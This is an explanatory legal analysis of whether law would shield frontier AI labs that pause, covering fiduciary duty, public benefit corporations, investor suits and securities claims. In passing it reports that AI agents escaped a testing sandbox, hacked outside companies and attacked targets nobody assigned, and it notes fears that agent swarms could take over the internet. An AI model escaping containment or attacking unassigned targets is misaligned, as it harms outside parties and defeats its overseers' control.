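# Would regulation protect frontier AI companies that want to pause?

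## The argument and the companies it concerns

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. During 2026 the heads of several frontier labs said publicly that the technology should advance more slowly, and some added that no company could achieve this alone. A number of people in and around the labs conclude that the companies need a law. They reason that if a statute or a regulator required a company to slow down, its investors would have no ground to sue and its rivals would have to slow down as well.

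The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a reply to the labs' employees from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Whether he is right depends on separate questions of company law, competition and antitrust law, and the argument could be right on one and wrong on another.

The argument also depends on whether "slow down" means pausing or pacing. Pausing means halting the training, internal use or release of a company's most capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. The labs' leaders mostly ask for pacing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a reporter on Capitol Hill "I wouldn't use the word deceleration" and spoke instead of a need to pace development as models improve.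 *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the exchange. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He announced in the same essay that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That delay is itself a small pause, so pausing and pacing differ less in practice than these statements suggest.

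### What the labs' leaders asked for in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. Anthropic called a worldwide slowdown "likely a good thing" but did not offer to slow down first. According to the law firm Shumaker's *Client Alert*, the company said a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, with rules that others could verify, and would have to include both the United States and China.

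On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, on 28 July, the next request came from staff of several frontier labs, who published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and a few days later the blogger Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

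The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for a pause. They turned to government because of what they called "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

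Amodei (2026) then made the case at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought the labs could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and if they used that time for alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend).

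Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, employee-level access. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step whether or not anyone else followed. Second, frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support. Third, democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

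The news site Infobae pointed out that Anthropic had promised on its own only to let others monitor it, and had left slowing down to agreements that did not yet exist. That was a fair reading in September, but later events have made it less accurate. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced the six-week delay. A lab can evidently slow down somewhat by itself, though six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

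Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied to the September essay the day it came out and agreed with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman disagreed with Amodei on one point. Amodei wanted the US government to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that the labs could hold certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

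President Trump dismissed the concern, calling the idea of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX", Tom's Hardware reported. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had given a more practical reason for refusing four days before the essay: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Not everyone in the industry wants to slow down either. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were not in favour, according to Business Today's *AI safety or market control?*.

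### Five claims and a counterclaim

The argument for a law comes to five claims:

1. Directors who pause by choice risk losing lawsuits by investors.
2. A binding rule (a statute, regulation or order that a company must obey on pain of penalty) removes that risk.
3. Competition from rivals defeats any restraint that one company adopts alone.
4. Antitrust law blocks a private agreement among rivals to slow down together.
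5. A binding rule solves both the competitive problem and the antitrust problem.

Few lab leaders make the claim about investors. That claim depends on fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors to act with care and loyalty toward the corporation and its stockholders, whereas Amodei's September essay relies on competition and antitrust law. Law professors come closer to making the claim. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic's safety decisions hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would "have reasons to exert some pressure on the company". But investors can exert pressure without suing, and directors can win if they are sued. Outside commentators sometimes cite fiduciary duty explicitly, though they may be referring to the big technology companies that finance the labs rather than the labs' own boards.

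A binding rule would offer directors cover, meaning that their company would be protected from legal or competitive harm because a law or order requires what it does. The legal value of cover depends on how much legal risk a voluntary pause would carry. If courts would dismiss an investor's suit over a voluntary pause anyway, a law making the pause compulsory would give directors little added protection from investors.

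The claim about competition has far more support inside the labs. Anthropic made it in June, the employees made it in July, and Altman has described the rivalry among developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", NPR reported. This is a collective-action problem, in which all the developers would gain from joint restraint but each has reason not to restrain itself alone. OpenAI's history also gives the claim some support. A contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the company's voluntary commitments proved fragile under commercial pressure.

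Some evidence also supports Sinofsky. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, though no law required it to. But Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that this happened "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". A lab with a comfortable lead can wait a few months without falling behind. The claim that regulation would protect a lab that wants to pause is strongest for labs that have no lead or are about to lose one.

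Antitrust law matters here because the obvious way for companies to slow a race is to agree to slow down together. In June, the legal writer Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had proposed. The risk of a lawsuit, at least, is real. Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down.

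Amodei has asked for two different remedies. The waiver he wanted in September would work as a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects certain conduct from suit without requiring it. A wide enough safe harbour would let the labs agree to slow down, but any of them could still refuse and race ahead. In November he went further and called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match, according to Ortutay. Such a law would bind a reluctant rival, but only one within its reach, and Bessent's remark about China is an objection to this part of the argument.

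Critics of the labs reply that the companies oppose the very rules they say they need. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill on which even Anthropic went from opposition to hedged support. The charge fits some labs better than others. Anthropic has broken with its rivals by pushing for safety regulation, Semafor reported, and Amodei criticised a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. According to thezvi's record of his remarks, Altman said in July that he was open to mandatory testing of models before release but that the "right version matters a lot", a view a company can sincerely hold while opposing every bill that comes up.

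Another accusation is almost the opposite. Semafor reported that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour the company over its competitors. The French AI company Mistral has made a similar complaint about "some incumbents", according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. According to a commentary on the legal site Lawfare, Amodei has argued that regulation should place fewer hurdles before smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. If he means it, the charge of regulatory capture is weaker, except where the competitor is another frontier lab. A company could also deserve both accusations if it backed the rules that suit it and opposed the rest.

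### The companies and the suits they could face

Five American companies matter most here. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and the other three are ordinary business corporations. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and SpaceX had listed in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI also filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, NPR reported.

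| Company | Legal form | Shares | Its leader on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Amodei proposed the three steps |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit foundation | Not listed | Altman agreed on pacing |
| Alphabet (Google, Google DeepMind) | Ordinary corporation | Listed | Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, agreed |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Listed | Zuckerberg does not favour a slowdown |
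| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | Ordinary corporation | Listed since June 2026 | Musk agreed |

The argument involves three kinds of lawsuit. In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors. In a securities class action, investors allege that false or incomplete statements distorted the price they paid for their shares. In an antitrust suit, customers, competitors or the government allege that companies unlawfully restrained competition, for instance by agreeing to hold back their products. A board that pauses alone has to consider derivative suits, and securities suits too if it has told investors something different. If it arranges the pause with rivals, it has to consider antitrust suits.

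Anthropic's ownership helps explain why stockholders who opposed a pause might sue. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect or remove a majority of the board, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). If the founders voted together, outside stockholders could not outvote them, but they could sell their shares, complain or sue.

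The resistance might also start inside the company, where it would not require a lawsuit. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, NPR reported, and all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Tallarita told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its control.

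Contracts and financing terms also make a pause costly. Anthropic has taken on $6.2 billion of debt, according to The Korea Times. It also agreed in 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

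## Can investors sue directors for choosing to pause?

Investors can sue over almost any decision that costs them money, but the threat of a suit over a voluntary pause would deter directors only if the suit had a fair chance of success. It would have very little chance in Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta are chartered.

Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, so stockholders cannot order it to train or release a model. They can only claim afterwards that the directors broke their fiduciary duty. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) distinguished the standard of conduct, which describes what directors are supposed to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when someone claims they failed to do it. The standard of review is usually much easier for directors to meet, so anyone who looks only at the standard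 of conduct will overestimate the legal risk of a pause.

### The stages of a stockholder suit

A pause that cut profits would hurt the company directly and its stockholders only through their shares. A stockholder's suit would therefore be derivative, and any damages would go to the company. Under what lawyers call the demand requirement, the stockholder must, before filing, either ask the board to bring the claim itself or explain why asking would be pointless. Delaware judges do not assume that asking is pointless just because the directors would be suing themselves. Under a test that the state's Supreme Court adopted in 2021, the judge considers whether each director got a material personal benefit from the decision, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depends on somebody who did or does. The stockholder can go ahead without the board only if this is true of at least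 half of the directors, and must plead specific facts to show it, usually before getting any documents through the lawsuit.

Directors who vote for a pause will rarely fail this test, because most of them own company stock and lose money along with the other stockholders if the price falls. A director with a large stake in a competitor that gained from the delay would be an exception. If the stockholder does ask the board to sue and the board refuses, courts normally treat the refusal like any other business decision.

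If a suit got past this stage, the court would apply the business judgment rule. Under this presumption, courts leave a board's decision alone, wise or not, if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. Joy v. North, a 1982 federal appeals case that the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted in its McRitchie opinion, gives one reason for the rule. Investors can spread their money over many companies, so courts need not go out of their way to protect them from one company's risky choice. The same reasoning applies to a pause, since an investor who thinks Anthropic too cautious can also buy Alphabet shares. But the rule has limits. The bank directors in Joy failed to get their case dismissed because the bank had kept lending to a troubled property developer until the loans exceeded the legal limit for one borrower.

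The old case that most resembles a pause is Shlensky v. Wrigley, which an Illinois appeals court decided in 1968. A minority stockholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the club would not install lights and play home games at night, as every other major-league team did, and he blamed its losses on that choice. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the shares, allegedly thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about how night games would affect the neighbourhood. The court rejected the suit, finding no allegation of fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. It added that there could be a business reason for the choice, since a declining neighbourhood might keep fans away and lower the value of the ballpark. An Illinois decision does not bind a Delaware judge, but the reasoning is orthodox, and Wrigley's position was like that of a lab that holds back while all its rivals go ahead.

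Directors would probably owe no damages even if they had been grossly careless, for instance by voting for a long pause after a ten-minute call with no papers. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and nearly every large Delaware company has such a clause. This protection, called exculpation, does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or transactions from which a director took an improper personal benefit. Officers get less protection because the clause cannot shield them in a derivative suit. A chief executive who held back a model on his own authority would therefore run somewhat more risk than a board that voted to do it.

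A plaintiff's remaining grounds are disloyalty, bad faith and waste. Waste means giving away the company's assets for so little that no sensible businessperson could agree to it, and a pause that plausibly lowers the risk of a serious accident is clearly not waste. Disloyalty usually involves a director's own gain, which a pause seldom brings. The harder cases concern motive, because a director can act in bad faith without personal gain by deliberately pursuing something other than the good of the company.

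### The reason the board gives

In 1916 the Ford Motor Company stopped paying special dividends although it had plenty of cash, and the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. Henry Ford lost on the dividends largely because he testified that the company had made too much money and that he wanted to share the benefits with workers and car buyers. In Dodge v. Ford (1919), Michigan's Supreme Court said that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders", a passage that the Delaware Court of Chancery was still quoting in 2024. The Michigan court made the company pay about $19 million in dividends. But it refused to stop Ford from building a huge new plant, which the Dodges had also challenged, because the judges did not think they should run a car business. A decision to pause training looks more like the decision to build the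 plant than the decision to withhold dividends.

eBay v. Newmark (2010) is the Delaware case that should worry a board that is open about pausing for the public good. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran the classified-ads site craigslist largely as a free community service, and eBay owned about 28% of it. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a poison pill, which makes it prohibitively expensive to build up a large stake. They defended it as a way to protect the site's public-spirited culture. Chancellor William Chandler struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not use their powers to defend a policy openly aimed at something other than the company's value to stockholders. He did not order craigslist to charge for more of its ads. He also examined the pill more strictly than an ordinary business decision, because the directors had adopted it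 as a defence against another stockholder. The case is therefore weak authority for overturning a pause, but it shows that directors can lose the court's deference by announcing an unselfish purpose.

In McRitchie, the Delaware Court of Chancery used Revlon, a 1986 takeover case, to explain how directors' motives can make them liable. Revlon's directors had preferred one bidder partly because he promised to support the price of the company's notes. Under the rule from that case, a board may look after other groups if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Once Revlon was up for sale for cash, helping the noteholders could bring its stockholders no such benefit. The directors breached their duty of loyalty simply by putting another group first, and exculpation does not cover disloyalty. A sale leaves less room for other interests than day-to-day business does.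 Still, if the board of an ordinary corporation paused for humanity's sake and accepted that its stockholders would be permanently worse off, it would be putting humanity ahead of them, as Revlon's directors did with the noteholders.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to get around this by arguing for a broader view of stockholders' interests. Most investors own shares in many companies, he said, so directors who serve them should avoid harming the economy as a whole. Laster dismissed the suit, reasoning that directors owe their duty to stockholders as investors in that one company and need not give up its profits to protect investors' other holdings. He acknowledged that a company can profit by polluting when others bear the harm, and mentioned prohibitions and taxes as ways for the law to address this.

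This partly supports the case for a binding rule. Fiduciary duty will not make Meta or Alphabet slow down for the world's benefit, and at least in principle it forbids their directors to sacrifice the company for that purpose. But directors may slow down to benefit the company. Kramer Levin's client note *Court dismisses stockholder suit against Meta* highlights the passage in which Laster accepted that pursuing long-term value can involve weighing "how a decision affects stakeholders, the economy, and society".

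The directors of an ordinary corporation are therefore legally safe if they honestly believe that a pause protects the company's long-term value. A frontier lab's directors could plausibly believe this, because a model that broke into other companies' systems could bring lawsuits, lost customers and hostile regulation. They can also point to what other companies have paid for ignoring safety problems. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting the stockholders who had raised them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

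Directors must sincerely believe that the pause serves the company's long-term value, because good faith depends on what they actually intended. Their emails may become evidence in the case. If a board had told its staff that the pause would ruin the company but save humanity, it would have trouble convincing a judge that it acted for long-term value.

### What changes in a public benefit corporation

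Anthropic and OpenAI need to worry much less about how they word their reasons, because they are public benefit corporations, a form Delaware created in 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020). Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' returns against other interests, and requires the company's charter to name its public benefit. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Newmark and Buckmaster had no such clause to cite. Anthropic's directors could say openly that they had delayed a model for humanity's benefit, provided they had also considered what the delay would cost stockholders.

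Under section 365, directors who make a balancing decision satisfy their duties if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Proving that a decision fails that last test would be almost as hard for a plaintiff as proving waste. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless there is a conflict, or the charter provides otherwise, getting the balance wrong does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of exculpation. An unselfish motive that could expose directors to damages in an ordinary corporation should therefore not do so in a PBC whose charter has the usual exculpation clause.

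There is hardly any case law on these provisions, so nobody can be sure how a judge would treat a PBC board that gave stockholders' interests no weight. The statute requires the board to balance those interests against others, which it can't do if it ignores them. A court might order such a board to reconsider, even if it could not make the directors pay damages.

The Delaware Code also limits who may sue. Members of the public cannot sue the directors under section 365, even if the company's conduct harms them. Section 367 allows only stockholders to sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they file. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

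Anthropic's listing made this condition far easier to meet. The company priced its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Since 2% of that would be about $30 billion of stock, the $2 million figure applies. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares, which one rich investor or a small fund could easily hold. The number of shares needed depends on the market price on the day of the suit, so if a pause had pushed the price down to $50, the plaintiffs would need 40,000. OpenAI is not listed, so anyone challenging how its board strikes the balance still needs the full 2%.

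The current text covers individual suits, derivative suits and every other kind, so plaintiffs cannot avoid the threshold by presenting the claim as something other than a derivative suit. The older wording, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits. But the threshold applies only to complaints about the balance, so a stockholder who accused Anthropic's directors of enriching themselves would not need $2 million of stock. At an ordinary Delaware corporation, a single share is enough to bring a derivative suit. In either kind of company, the plaintiff in a derivative suit must have held stock when the board acted, so nobody can buy shares after a pause in order to bring a derivative suit over it.

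### Who can remove the directors

At many companies, directors who upset investors have more to fear from a shareholder vote than from a lawsuit, but ordinary investors cannot vote out the board at any of the five frontier labs.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's founders cast their 50.1% of the votes through Founder LLC, a company that holds a single Class F share. That share's vote determines who fills the minority of board seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. Any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, and issuing more shares to the public does not dilute their power.

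The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that the arrangement ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so outsiders could replace only about a third of them in any year.

Anthropic's structure also helps its board in court. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, which makes it harder to argue that the directors they choose acted for private gain. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace a majority of the board, which can dismiss him. So the trust could in principle install a board that wanted to pause when he did not.

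OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its PBC and can remove them at any time. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that, on safety and security questions, the PBC's directors would consider only the company's mission and disregard stockholders' returns. If OpenAI's board paused for safety reasons, a stockholder would have little basis for complaining that the board gave too little weight to profit.

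At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold shares with ten votes each. Laster recorded that Zuckerberg owned only 13.6% of Meta's equity but had majority control, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. The founders' voting control protects directors from outside investors, but not from the founders themselves. Meta directors who voted for a slowdown against Zuckerberg's wishes could lose their seats, even though the business judgment rule would protect them from damages.

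SpaceX, which Musk controls, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas has since made suits against directors harder still through Senate Bill 29, which took effect in May 2025 and wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. A plaintiff who challenges a board's decision must now prove a breach of duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The law also lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding for bringing a derivative suit, as high as 3% of its shares. SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion when it listed in June, according to the Los Angeles Times, so 3% would have been about $52 billion of stock. Few investors apart from Musk and the largest funds could assemble that much.

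| Company | Who can replace the directors | Stock needed to sue over a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for the majority, the founders for the rest | $2 million, for a claim about the balance |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | 2%, for a claim about the balance |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, voting together | One share |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | One share |
| SpaceX | Musk | Up to 3%, if the company sets a minimum |

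### A six-month pause that costs $10 billion

Suppose the board of a company about the size of Anthropic halts the training and release of new models for six months, and the company loses $10 billion of revenue. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), so the pause would cost the company roughly a quarter of its expected revenue for the half-year.

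Suppose first that the company is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Its safety staff report that a new model attacked targets nobody had given it. The directors read the report, get an estimate of $10 billion in lost sales, hear from managers who want to go ahead, and vote for the pause. The minutes record their belief that an accident would do the company more harm than the delay. A stockholder sues without first asking the board to bring the suit. Unless at least half of the directors had a conflict or faced a real prospect of liability, the judge would dismiss the case at the demand stage. Even if the case continued, the business judgment rule would protect the decision, and the judge would not weigh the lost sales against the danger.

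The directors' belief would be easy to defend. Even if the whole $10 billion would have been profit, it would be only about 0.7% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The pause would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a company-destroying accident by about 0.7 percentage points. The belief would be harder to defend if rivals used the six months to take customers permanently. If the pause cost the company a tenth of its value, or $150 billion, the board would have to believe that it lowered the chance of ruin by ten percentage points. Reasonable directors could disagree about that, and the business judgment rule leaves such decisions to boards.

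Investors might win if the directors instead wrote in the minutes that they expect the pause to leave stockholders permanently worse off, that no benefit to the company will make up for it, and that they are doing it for humanity. The plaintiff can then argue from Revlon and eBay that the board knowingly put another interest first. The presumption of good faith would be at risk, several directors may face a real prospect of liability, and exculpation would not apply.

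Investors would still have to prove what the company lost. The $10 billion is revenue, and a company that sells less also spends less on serving customers. The Business Times reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, so it would be hard to show that each lost dollar of sales was a lost dollar of profit. The older cases do not suggest a large award either, since none of the four ended with directors paying damages for holding back a product. In Dodge the company had to pay a dividend, in eBay the court cancelled a defensive device, and the plaintiffs in Shlensky and McRitchie got nothing.

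If the company is a PBC with a purpose like Anthropic's, the same confession would hurt the directors much less, because acting for humanity is part of their job. They would be wise to delete the remark that nothing could make up for the stockholders' loss and to record how they took that loss into account, perhaps by pausing for six months instead of twelve or by continuing to sell existing models. The plaintiffs would need $2 million of stock to sue over how the directors balanced the stockholders' interests against the company's purpose, and they would have to show that no sensible person could approve the decision. Even then, exculpation should cover directors who had no conflict of interest. The investors would also have bought their stock after the company warned in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

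A plaintiff might also argue that a pause on this scale was reckless because it endangered the company, but Anthropic could lose $10 billion of revenue and stay solvent. At the end of June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to figures from its filing that thezvi reproduces. It then raised roughly $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares at $83.

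### Costs and pressure that do not depend on winning

Directors may want to avoid being sued even if they would win. Weak cases can take years. McRitchie filed his in 2022, and the judge didn't dismiss it until April 2024, although it never got past the first motion. Other cases last far longer. Stockholders of the Walt Disney Company sued in 1997 over a severance package worth about $130 million. The case went through a 37-day trial, and the directors won the final appeal in 2006. During a lawsuit, directors have to preserve their messages and sit through questioning. The company usually pays their lawyers, its insurer may raise the premium, and settling can look cheaper than defending a case the directors would win.

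These costs are small compared with the cost of the pause itself. A $50 million defence, for example, would add half of one percent to the cost of a $10 billion pause. A board willing to lose $10 billion will not change its mind over another $50 million. Litigation could matter more to individual directors, who gain little personally from a pause and would rather not spend years as defendants. Good insurance and careful record-keeping reduce that worry but do not remove it.

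Investors can also put pressure on directors without suing, and that pressure is harder to dismiss. Axios suggested before Anthropic's listing that its status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. Founders who cannot be outvoted can ignore a lower share price until the company has to raise more money. According to WFTV, Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within 12 months. Its cash would cover the first year. After that it depends on rapid growth or new capital, and investors who dislike its caution can charge more for that capital or refuse to provide it.

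Employees and business partners can put even more pressure on directors than stockholders can. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in the company and supplied its computing power, and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace got him reinstated within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the episode to argue that the labs had limited their stockholders' power but left themselves open to pressure from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large share in future profits. It predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will drift toward maximising profit as a result.

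One episode cannot establish that, and this one did not involve a pause. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but never clearly told the staff what he had done. Employees might accept a six-month delay that their own safety team had asked for. But OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive, and no investor won a case against them, yet they still had to reinstate him. Anthropic directors considering a pause would have good reason to study that episode more closely than Dodge v. Ford.

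Misunderstanding the law can also deter a board from pausing. The chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on 2017 work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that companies drop their social commitments partly because directors think they have a duty to maximise stockholder value. Directors who believe this may reject a pause that no Delaware court would punish. Their lawyers could correct the mistake in a short memo, without a new statute.

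## Securities suits and the slowdowns of 2026

The business judgment rule protects a board's decisions but not a company's statements to investors, so a lab that could lawfully pause might still lose a suit for misdescribing the pause. Investors bring these suits under federal securities law, usually as class actions, and any damages go to them rather than to the company.

A stockholder who thinks a pause was foolish can sue under securities law over false or misleading statements the company made about it, but not over the decision itself. In Santa Fe Industries v. Green (1977), minority stockholders complained that a majority owner had forced them out at too low a price. The owner had disclosed the relevant facts, and the US Supreme Court held that unfair treatment without deception or manipulation was not securities fraud.

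### Errors in a prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. Its main part is the prospectus, which goes to investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the law required it to include or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

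Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually do not need to have read the prospectus. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate. Exculpation does not protect the directors, because it covers only their fiduciary duties under state law.

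Courts judge a registration statement by its text on the day it took effect. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October and promised on the cover page to keep amending it as necessary until it took effect. It priced its shares on 18 November, so it had about three weeks to add anything new about its training plans.

Companies often get into trouble by describing something that has already happened as a risk. Before its 2012 listing, Facebook warned that the growing use of mobile phones might hurt its advertising revenue. Investors later alleged that this was already happening and that Facebook had privately led the banks' analysts to cut their forecasts. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2013. A lab that told investors it "may" delay training after it had already decided to do so would invite the same complaint.

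### The most Anthropic could owe under section 11

To calculate damages for each share, the court takes the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price, and subtracts the share's value when the suit begins or, if the buyer has already sold, the sale price. Total damages can't exceed the largest possible loss per share multiplied by the number of shares in the offering.

Anthropic and its co-founders marketed about 825 million shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut*. They sold 980 million, and the banks then bought another 147 million under an option, as Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports. If the price fell from the $83 sale price to $70, the upper bound would be $14.7 billion for all 1.127 billion shares, compared with $10.7 billion for the 825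 million marketed.

The price dropped below $83 for a time. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the close on 24 November as $81.91. The later prices in this table come from *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), on the German site finanzen.net.

| Share price | When | Loss per share from $83 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81.91 | Close on 24 November | $1.09 | $1.2 billion |
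| $73.85 | Low on 25 November | $9.15 | $10.3 billion |
| $70.00 | Hypothetical | $13.00 | $14.7 billion |
| $121.04 | Close on 3 December | None | None |

Investors who still held their shares on 3 December had no section 11 damages to claim. Those who had sold below $83 in late November could claim the difference if they found a material error in the prospectus.

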